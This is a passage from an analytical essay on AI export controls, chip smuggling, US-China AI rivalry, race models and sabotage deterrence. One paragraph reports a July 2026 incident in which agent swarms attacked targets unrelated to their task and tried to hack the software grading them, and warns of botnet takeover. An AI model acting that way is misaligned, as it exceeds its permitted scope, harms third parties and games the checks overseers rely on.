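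The fallback may be weakest at the work a government most needs it for. In July 2026 the British and American AI testing institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent weaknesses in browser software. It never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so in about 20 of the 41 cases. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results from those models. Moonshot has since published the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may have narrowed the gap.

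Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to use at least two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, to keep an open-weight model in reserve, and to regularly test that they can switch. This makes technical sense but is diplomatically awkward. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American chips, so it can't freely use Chinese suppliers as a backup. In October 2026 the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). An ally that relies on a Chinese model might reasonably wonder whether Washington will ask it to do the same.

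For most countries, a modest supply of domestic chips and a stored open model are a better investment than a national frontier model. They cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars rather than billions, and the country can use them on the day it loses access to foreign AI.

### Selling AI to allies who fear losing it

The United States wants other countries to build on American AI. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme for exporting "full-stack" packages, in which groups of American companies offer chips, cloud services, models and applications together. The government can support these exports with diplomacy and finance. A country that buys a package gets a working system sooner than if it assembled one itself, and American companies gain customers who might otherwise have gone to Huawei or DeepSeek.

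But a state that buys everything from one country also gives that country's government the power to cut off its entire supply. After the directive of June 2026, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Washington restored access within three weeks. American AI companies have good reason to oppose another withdrawal because they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, but they had the same reason in June and it did not prevent the directive.

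Satellite navigation is a discouraging precedent. The United States deliberately made its civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe was an ally and could use GPS for free, but still built its own system, Galileo. Russia restored its system and China built one too, and the alternatives together cost tens of billions of dollars. Frontier AI is a harder case for the customer because models become outdated much faster than navigation satellites, which can still guide ships after ten years.

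Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that allies negotiate for published rules on when the United States may restrict a model, advance notice, exemptions for allies, and compensation if it breaks the agreement. Advance notice may be the most useful of these, since three months would give a bank or power company time to move its work to another model. A stronger guarantee would let the ally keep a licensed copy of the weights on its own machines, so that the United States could not withdraw the model. The United States would probably offer this to very few countries, because it would lose that power and American companies would worry about theft.

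### The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Some allies have much more to bargain with than others. The United States cannot deny China advanced chips on its own, because the Netherlands makes the lithography machines, Taiwan makes the chips, and South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory. Japan makes other essential chipmaking machines and most of the light-sensitive coatings for advanced chips.

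When these countries adopt controls later than the United States, buyers can stock up in the meantime. Washington restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022, but Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment began only in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring export licenses for ASML's better immersion machines that September. Chinese factories used the delay to buy machines that will run for decades. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, partly because other customers had postponed their orders.

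The United States can put pressure on these suppliers through its foreign direct product rules, since their products depend on American technology. When it extended the rules on chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had similar controls of their own, but not South Korea or Taiwan. Samsung and SK Hynix also have a strong reason to cooperate, because they need American permission to bring equipment into their large memory factories in China.

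Cooperation would be easier to sustain through a formal group. During the Cold War, Western countries coordinated their embargo through a committee, COCOM. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus and includes Russia, so it is nearly useless for restricting sales to China quickly. The United States has relied on separate deals instead, and each partner must weigh American pressure against lost sales and Chinese retaliation, as the Dutch found with Nexperia.

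These suppliers could ask for guaranteed access to frontier models in return. The Netherlands would have a strong case, because American companies could not get their best chips without ASML's machines. The Netherlands could not easily withhold them, since ASML makes key parts of its light sources in California and earns much of its income from factories that supply American firms. But Washington would find it hard to ignore a Dutch request for three months' notice. Countries without such a supplier would do better to negotiate together.

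## How firms treat strategic assets

Private firms own most of the assets in the AI supply chain, including the machines that give the Netherlands its bargaining power. Business scholars had a theory of strategic assets long before Ding and Dafoe, and the two theories differ on an important point.

### What "strategic" means in business

Barney (2000), in *Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage*, first published in 1991, argues that a resource can keep a firm ahead of its competitors for a long time if it is valuable, rare, hard to imitate and hard to replace with something else. Amit and Schoemaker (1993), in *Strategic Assets and Organizational Rent*, use the term "strategic assets" for resources and skills of this kind that are also "appropriable", meaning that the firm can keep the profits they bring. Their examples include a well-managed brand, a large base of existing users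 and the ability to develop products quickly. Competitors can't easily buy such assets, and spending twice as much on them usually doesn't halve the time they take to build.

In both theories, strategic assets are scarce and hard to copy, but the theories differ on who gets the benefit. An asset is strategic to a firm if the firm can keep the gains, and to a state if much of the gain or loss falls on others, so that the firm ignores it. A soft-drink brand can therefore be worth billions to its owner without affecting the balance of power. Nvidia's CUDA software is strategic in both senses, because it earns the company money and also helps American AI in ways that don't show up in Nvidia's accounts.

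Firms and governments usually agree on protecting a lead. Nvidia wants to keep its chip designs secret as much as the US government does. They disagree more often about selling to a rival state, publishing, and relying on one supplier. Nvidia uses TSMC to make its AI chips because TSMC is the best at it. If Nvidia paid to bring a second factory up to the same standard, its competitors could order chips there too, so it has reason to pay less than the country would like.

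### Chips designed to fit the rules

A firm can respond to a numerical limit by designing a product that fits under it and improving features the limit doesn't cover. After the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China with a total processing performance of about 2,370, roughly 15 percent of the H100's and just below 2,400, one of the rule's lower thresholds. The rule did not limit memory speed, and the H20 moves data to and from memory at 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, which makes it a good chip for running models.

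Redesigning chips to stay within export limits was legal, and any numerical limit gives firms a reason to do it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that she would control any such chip "the very next day", but the licence requirement for Nvidia's redesigned H20 came 16 months later.

Nvidia also tried to change the rules. It publicly opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, and in 2025 it opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have given American buyers first claim on scarce AI chips. The company said it already served them first. In his written statement to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang listed the principle that America should always get the most advanced chips first. The principle constrains Nvidia little if it is only a promise, whereas a law would have let officials check its order book.

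Nvidia has supporters in the White House. Huang testified that President Trump called him twice during Huang's brief absence as chief executive in November 2026. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance also offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. Meanwhile, senators of both parties were attacking Huang. Nvidia therefore deals with branches of government that disagree about the national interest, and it can seek support from whichever is friendlier.

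### The legal form of the H200 charge

The US government collects 25 percent of the value of the H200 chips that it lets Nvidia sell to China. The idea began in August 2025 with a 15 percent share of two chip firms' revenue from China. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, said that this share probably violated the Constitution's ban on taxing exports. The current charge is legally an import duty. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, and the Bureau of Industry and Security requires an American laboratory to test them in the United States before they go to China. The customs service collects the duty when the chips arrive for testing.

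The presidential proclamation that created the duty, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products and public agencies, so the duty falls almost entirely on chips that are going abroad. The proclamation also rules out "drawback", the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) concludes that the testing rule and the duty together amount to a 25 percent export fee.

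The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) raises three legal doubts about this duty. First, the president may "adjust" imports that threaten national security, but this duty seems meant to raise money from exports. Second, the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees in connection with export licences. Third, a duty on goods imported only to be re-exported may amount to a tax on exports. The government can reply that the duty might also apply to some chips for domestic use and would not apply to chips made in America. Lawfare, a legal publication, calls the duty plainly illegal. Its opponents seem to have the better argument, but a court may never hear it, because Nvidia could lose its export licences if it sued and won.

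Economists often recommend taxing an activity that harms others, so that whoever profits from it takes the harm into account. The H200 duty would do this only by luck, since nobody set the rate by estimating the harm. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $30,000, and the duty is $7,500. Nvidia still earns $12,500, so it will sell the chip even if the sale does $25,000 of damage to American security. The country would then be $5,000 worse off after counting the duty and the profit. Only a duty above $20,000 would stop the sale. The duty also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

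### Megaspeed and the denial of May 2025

In May 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He pointed out that Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons, so nobody could put one in a backpack. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public admission after long denials.

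The weight of the machines was never a good argument against the possibility of smuggling, because a lorry can carry two tons. The main suspicion about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, concerns its ownership. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) recounts the company's history, drawing on New York Times reporting. In November 2023, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, four days after its ownership passed to a newly created Singapore company. Three weeks before the transfer, Washington had tightened its rules to block sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, enough for 190 chips at $30,000 each. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, borrowed billions of dollars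 and bought billions' worth of AI chips without a licence, because on paper it was not Chinese.

Huang testified that he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025, a month after he spoke in Taipei. "No evidence" was a very strong claim from someone who knew about the investigation, although an investigation is not proof and he may have believed that it would find nothing.

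Megaspeed continued to get chips from other Nvidia customers despite the no-sell list. One may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. US rules did not forbid selling chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List, a public list of restricted firms, on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US blacklists Megaspeed* that Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive the same day. He had resigned less than two weeks earlier over extramarital affairs, including one with a Megaspeed executive who, US officials say, had contact with a Chinese spy agency. He says he never gave her confidential information. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

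### Who should know where chips end up

Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, who sell to cloud companies, who rent to customers. In his statement, Huang said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it "believed" was diverting them.

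The second claim is weaker than it sounds, because a seller who asks few questions will form few beliefs about the buyer. US export rules account for this by defining knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable. Investigators can infer that awareness if a seller deliberately avoided the facts. A cloud company with no customers and $5.7 million in the bank might well have given a seller reason to ask questions.

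Fines alone may not deter firms from exporting illegally. The maximum civil fine for an export violation is generally twice the value of the sale. If profit is 60 percent of the price, an illegal sale is profitable on average unless the chance of being caught and fined in full is above 30 percent (0.6 ÷ 2). Prison sentences and the loss of export rights are stronger deterrents, but prosecutors have to prove what the seller knew.

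Johnson reports that the November 2026 rule requires exporters, foundries and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing, the chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies could be "entrusted with America's most sensitive technology without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Council on Foreign Relations thinks investigators should go through the records of Nvidia and all its customers to find out how many chips went to which data centres. Only a government can compel all of those firms to hand over their records, so it must bear the final responsibility. Nvidia is still the best place to start because it made the chips.

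Technology could help detect smuggling. Nvidia now has software for this called Fleet Intelligence, and some members of Congress want chips to prove their location. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200 kilometres a millisecond, and the signal must go both ways, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. But a smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet, and a chip in Malaysia passes the test even if a Chinese company is renting it. Nvidia could at least use missed checks to identify which buyers to ask about.

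ASML can track its products much more easily than Nvidia can, because it sells far fewer lithography machines than Nvidia sells chips. Each machine is enormous and needs regular work by ASML's engineers, so the company knows where its machines are. The dispute over its exports is therefore almost entirely about which sales the state should allow. ASML has wanted to keep selling the older types to China, which provided over a third of its revenue in 2024, and its former chief executive warned that China would otherwise learn to build its own. The MATCH Act, a bill that the Council on Foreign Relations expects Congress to pass by the end of 2026, would ban all exports of immersion machines to China.

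### Labs that restrict access

Most leading American AI developers keep their weights secret and sell access to them. Secret weights fit Amit and Schoemaker's definition very well because they are scarce and hard to imitate, and the owner collects a fee for each use. OpenAI and Anthropic try to prevent distillation by forbidding customers to use their models' answers to train competing models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026) reports that both companies had tightened these limits by late November.

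Contracts do not stop someone who lies about who they are. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer might have that many in a few months, so such accounts are hard to spot individually.

The ban on training with a model's answers applies equally to start-ups in Texas and Hangzhou. Anthropic sees both as competitors, but to the US government the Texan start-up is an American asset. If the government adopted the companies' rules as its security policy, it would also protect those companies from domestic competition.

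In September 2025, Anthropic went further than the law required and stopped serving companies more than 50 percent owned by firms from China and other unsupported countries, wherever those companies operated. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Firms can therefore sometimes take harm to others into account. But the policy also benefited Anthropic, which wanted Washington's trust, and it made distillation harder. Megaspeed was certified four days after it changed owners, which suggests how easily a determined buyer could get around an ownership test.

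In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos Preview model by purpose, giving it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic but maintain software that billions of people use. Anthropic gave up some sales and gained a reputation for caution, while most of the benefit of safer software went to other people. The project also let a private company decide which banks and software makers would be protected first. An elected government has a better claim to make that choice, though it might have been slower.

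### Labs that publish

Other developers give their weights away, usually because they earn their money from something else. Amit and Schoemaker note that an asset's value can depend on what else the firm owns. Nvidia publishes models and sells the chips that run them, so a free model can bring it more customers. Huang also defended open models to the Senate as important to America's freedom to innovate. In 2024, Meta defended giving away its Llama models by saying that selling access to models was not its business.

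Chinese laboratories have a different reason for publishing their models. Many foreign companies would hesitate to send their documents to a server in Beijing, but they can run a downloaded model on their own machines. Publication also attracts engineers, free improvements and attention that a company such as Moonshot could hardly afford to buy. Some users then pay for its hosted service. The main drawback is that other companies can host the same model and undercut its maker.

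A published model is no longer scarce, so it stops being a strategic asset in the business sense. The developer's advantage then comes from what it has kept, such as its research team, its training data and its next model. The developer will publish if doing so is profitable, without considering what a foreign army might do with the weights or how much its own country gains when the rest of the world builds on them.

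### How states bind firms

One way governments can make a firm consider such effects is to attach conditions to a subsidy. Firms that took money under the CHIPS and Science Act agreed not to expand advanced chipmaking in China by more than 5 percent for ten years. The condition binds only firms that accept the money, and a company that expects to earn more in China can refuse the subsidy.

A government can also buy part of a firm. In August 2025 the United States agreed to take 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, about 10 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion. Most of the money came from CHIPS Act grants that Intel had not yet received. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so the shares give it little control over what Intel builds.

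A less noticed term of the government's deal with Intel is more useful than the stake itself. If Intel no longer owns at least 51 percent of its factory business, the government may buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share. If the shares were worth $50 by then, Intel's other shareholders would in effect lose $30 on each share the government bought. This discourages Intel from selling the factories, the decision on which its interest and the country's are most likely to differ. However, the deal also cancelled the government's right to recover grants it had already paid. A government that wants a second source of advanced chips would probably gain more from conditions on production than from a tenth of the profits.

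Licences need no public money and give officials influence over every sale. They are also easy to abuse, because a firm that needs more licences will seldom contest what officials demand, as the H200 charge shows. Blacklisting is harsher and slower. It cuts a firm off from future supplies, but Megaspeed already had its chips, and its owners could start again under another name.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

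In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, an American supplier, a supply-chain risk, a form of blacklisting that obliges defence contractors to keep the company's Claude models out of their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions.

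The dispute between Anthropic and the government is about dependence on a supplier, as was the closure of the rayon producer Avtex. Unlike Avtex, Anthropic did not want to stop supplying, but it wanted a say in how the government used its product. The government's worry is reasonable, because an AI developer can close an account or train the next version to refuse certain tasks, while a rifle maker has no say over rifles the army already owns. Officers might discover a refusal in the middle of an operation.

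In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. According to a November briefing by HSF Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. The two rulings are compatible, since officials may want to punish a supplier that also poses a real risk.

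The majority's argument applies to every developer, since any of them can influence its models. That includes companies that accept all of the Pentagon's terms today but might change their minds after a change of chief executive or a staff revolt. If the danger is the supplier's control, the Pentagon needs the same protections as a dependent ally: a second supplier, its own copy of the weights and advance notice of changes. Blacklisting one company provides none of these and leaves the Pentagon with fewer suppliers.

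By June, officials elsewhere in the government were creating a way for federal agencies to use Anthropic's Mythos to repair their own systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). That same month, the government briefly barred foreigners from using the company's best models. A government that considers a model too valuable for foreigners to use has a strong reason to settle with its developer. Other developers have probably also noticed that Anthropic lost the customer after asking for written limits, and some may decide not to raise objections until their models are already in use.

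## Restricting AI for advantage and restricting it for safety

Governments restrict AI for advantage, to keep a rival state behind, and for safety, because an accident or attack could hurt every country. Safety restrictions aim to keep a dangerous ability from spreading or to slow its development everywhere. Officials often give both reasons for the same rule.

Restricting AI for advantage requires a rivalrous externality, but restricting it for safety does not. If an American developer skimps on testing and its AI damages power grids around the world, the developer bears very little of the loss, and the United States gains no advantage over China. In Ding and Dafoe's terms, this danger resembles damage to the ozone layer. Governments have good reason to act on it, and to do so together.

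The two aims lead to different policies:

| Question | Control for advantage | Control for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Whom should a government restrict? | The rival and its suppliers | Anyone who could cause the harm, including domestic firms and allies |
| Should it share safety methods? | Only if they do little else for the rival | Yes, including with the rival |
| Should it accept limits itself? | Only if the rival gives up more | Yes, if it can check that others keep to them |

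In June 2026, for example, the US government gave a safety reason for barring foreigners from two Anthropic models. The order as written would have cut off a Canadian hospital but let an American criminal keep using the models.

Even a government that wants to share safety methods with a rival will find it difficult, because many of these methods also make AI more useful. A method that makes models follow instructions more reliably would prevent accidents in a Chinese laboratory, but it would also help the Chinese air force. A method for detecting runaway AI agents is easier to share, since it adds little to what the rival's models can do.

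### Nuclear weapons and runaway agents

Nuclear non-proliferation serves both advantage and safety. The treaty of 1968 let five states keep their nuclear weapons, while the other members promised not to acquire any. In return, the five promised to negotiate about disarmament, and the other members got help with civilian nuclear power. This arrangement clearly suited the five. But the United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the treaty together, and Washington later pressed its own partners South Korea and Taiwan to give up weapons programmes. That pressure is hard to explain as a way to beat Moscow, but it makes sense if every new arsenal adds to the risk of nuclear war.

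The two rivals also shared an interest in safety methods. In the early 1960s American officials publicly described the coded locks that keep a crew from arming a weapon without permission, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt them. After 1991 the United States spent billions of dollars helping Russia guard and dismantle its weapons, because a stolen warhead could have exploded anywhere.

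Both countries were much slower to limit themselves. In 1963 they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, where the fallout drifted across borders, but they kept testing underground and building more weapons. They gave up a practice that harmed everyone and that they had little military need for, which is probably the most one can expect from early agreements on AI.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents better shows how AI itself might go wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that graded them. The damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI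 is his competitor, but he adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

Denying chips to China would not have prevented this accident, because the agents belonged to an American company. A government worried about accidents should start with the developers of the most capable models, most of whom are American. If a Chinese laboratory worked out how to stop such a swarm, the US government would badly want to know how. The losses from a botnet would not be exactly equal. If it cost the United States $300 billion and China $200 billion, China would gain in relative terms, but it would still be $200 billion poorer, and only a government that cared about nothing except its rank would welcome that.

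### Time, bargaining and suspicion

Some people defend restricting AI for advantage as a means to safety. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes extending the American lead over China, both to gain time for managing risks and to increase American leverage. If American developers are nine months ahead, they can spend three of those months on testing and still be in front.

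*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models how much compute a laboratory might free for safety research by pausing. At full speed, the modeled laboratory puts half of its compute into more capable models and 5 percent into safety, and it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If it paused and moved the half spent on more capable models to safety, it would have 11 times as much compute for safety research (55 percent of its total instead of 5 percent).

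However, a pause still carries risk because the existing system remains in use. The model treats this risk separately from the risk of training a stronger system. If the chance of catastrophe from use is 1 percent a month, it is 11 percent over a year. The pause is worthwhile only if researchers learn enough to reduce the later risks by more than that.

The larger problem is that pausing uses up a developer's lead. A government that wanted the lead for safety would accept this, whereas one that wanted it for advantage would urge the developer to hurry. Amodei hopes to avoid this choice through a coordinated slowdown, which he thinks could give developers time without sacrificing the American lead. That requires China to slow down as well, either by agreement or because it lacks chips.

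The United States could also use chip controls in bargaining, for example by offering to relax them if China accepted inspections of its largest training runs. So far it has relaxed them for money, letting Nvidia export H200 chips to China in return for 25 percent of their value, without obtaining any Chinese commitment on safety.

Denying a rival technology can also make it distrust sincere warnings. Amodei's essay of September 2026 asked the AI industry to slow down and asked Washington to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry saw the essay as more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony". A Chinese scholar pointed out that Anthropic competes with China's open models. The ministry has its own reasons to discredit chip controls, but the suspicion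 is understandable because Anthropic also argues that democracies must lead in AI and should protect their advantage in compute. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes the warning seriously but objects to using it as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry.

A country that fears falling behind may also take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race game in which unsafe development was faster. Players chose it more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponents' latest moves. A game is weak evidence about governments, but the result is a reason to doubt that a losing rival will become more careful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing leaves researchers less time with each generation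 of models before the next one arrives, so developers understand less about safety at every level of capability.

The behavior of Chinese developers only partly fits what the experiment would suggest. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to September 2026, which found that only 3.6 percent came with a safety report from the developer. But in the autumn of 2026, with the chip controls still in place, Tencent published an 81-page report that included independent tests, and Moonshot deliberately weakened the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Developers who are behind can evidently still be cautious, especially in a country whose government is so keen on control.

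### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; journal article 2016) presents a mathematical model of how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

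A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader's capability is greater than the next team's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can draw level by choosing s − Δ. Winning at that level is worth s − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI will be safe. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower will therefore cut its precautions and try to overtake if

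s − Δ > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > Δ/e.

The leader cannot be more careful than this without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. The risk of disaster is whatever remains:

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Risk if enmity is 0.5 | Risk if enmity is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

In this model, the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, and none when the two sides are tied. Chip denial should increase the lead (Δ), which makes the leader more cautious, but it may also increase enmity (e), which makes the leader less cautious. If denial raises Δ from 0.2 to 0.3 and e from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.375, and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 62.5 percent. In the model, denial makes AI safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion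 than it increases enmity. Nobody has measured either quantity for the United States and China.

The relevant enmity here is the follower's. If China were less afraid of what America would do with powerful AI, it would have less reason to take risks to overtake America, and American developers could be more careful. A believable promise about how the winner will behave can therefore allow more caution, as a longer lead would. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the model to study one such promise, a commitment by firms to share extraordinary profits from AI.

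Knowing the teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is 50 percent if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and 67 percent if everybody knows everyone's. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 percent. Inspections can still be useful to governments because, unlike the teams in the model, governments can make agreements, and they need information about each other to check that an agreement is working. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder trust.

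The model leaves out much more. Each team chooses its level of safety once, and the race ends when somebody wins. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead describes a race of many rounds, in which an unsafe developer moves faster but may have an accident and lose what it has gained. That risk gives developers a selfish reason to be careful. The 2013 model also leaves out safety research that one team could pass to another, and the AI that the losing teams build. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones, so a disaster could easily come from the developer in fourth place, however careful the leader was.

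### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to restrain one another by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction. If the United States seems close to building AI far more capable than anything China has, China has reason to disable the project, because it is in danger if the Americans lose control of the AI and may be at their mercy if they don't. It could do so by corrupting the training run, hacking the data centre's power supply or, as a last resort, bombing the data centre. If the United States expects such an attack, it has reason not to try to build the AI.

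This argument sets a limit on control for advantage, because a rival can tolerate a modest American lead but has reason to attack if that lead promises dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues consider extreme escalation the typical outcome of an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. A highly effective chip embargo might therefore be more dangerous than a moderately effective one.

Deterrence of this kind depends on seeing what the other side is doing. An analyst can find a large data centre in satellite images but can't tell from them whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Suppose Chinese intelligence watches 20 American projects and has a 5 percent chance per year of mistaking each one for a bid for dominance. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Beijing could wait for stronger evidence before acting,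 but then it would be more likely to miss a real bid.

Nuclear deterrence requires less foresight than sabotage, because a state can wait until it has been attacked and then retaliate, whereas a saboteur has to act beforehand, based on a forecast. A saboteur may also act too late, since destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of the weights elsewhere.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also object that sabotage could escalate into military conflict, and that MAIM becomes unstable once projects can withstand sabotage. Each country would have good reason to spread out its data centres, bury them or guard them better, and its rival would then have to strike earlier or harder. A corrupted training run might delay the target by only a few weeks, while bombing a data centre in Texas would be an act of war. The threats a government would most plausibly carry out may therefore be too weak to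 stop a determined rival. MAIM is more convincing as a warning against seeking dominance than as a way to keep the peace.

### "Joint guardrails" and the chip rule

The United States and China discussed AI several times in 2026. According to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), an earlier round of talks between their presidents ended with nothing signed. In September the two governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports. After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China's official account called for keeping AI "always under human control".

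Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was a little more specific. He says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the leaders agreed to have humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and not to let it act autonomously in "major military actions". These are very different limits, because a drone that picks out and destroys a single lorry has made a military decision but probably hasn't taken a major military action. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

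In the same week, the United States put its rule on remote access to AI chips into force. Bessent saw no conflict, and said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Governments have pursued both aims at once before. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline for emergencies while the Western embargo on strategic goods continued, and the hotline did not require either side to give up an advantage.

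An AI incident channel would require its users to disclose more. If a swarm of American agents began hijacking Chinese computers, a useful warning would have to describe how the agents spread and how to detect them. Those details would reveal something about the most capable American models, and perhaps an embarrassing failure at an American company. Officials focused mainly on advantage would be tempted to delay the warning, even though a few hours might matter a great deal.

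The November understanding is therefore only weak evidence that the two sides are restricting AI for safety. It is supposed to bind both, which is promising, but neither has accepted a limit that the other can check. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification methods. Agreement on either would be much better evidence than another statement about human control.

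### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

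Much of this looks like control for safety. Publishing the methods would have helped criminals everywhere carry out attacks. The companies say that the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, do not share the weaknesses. Those standards are public, so a bank in Shanghai can adopt them as freely as one in Chicago. Both companies also limited their own models, strengthening safeguards on commercial and internal ones so that they do not help develop such attacks.

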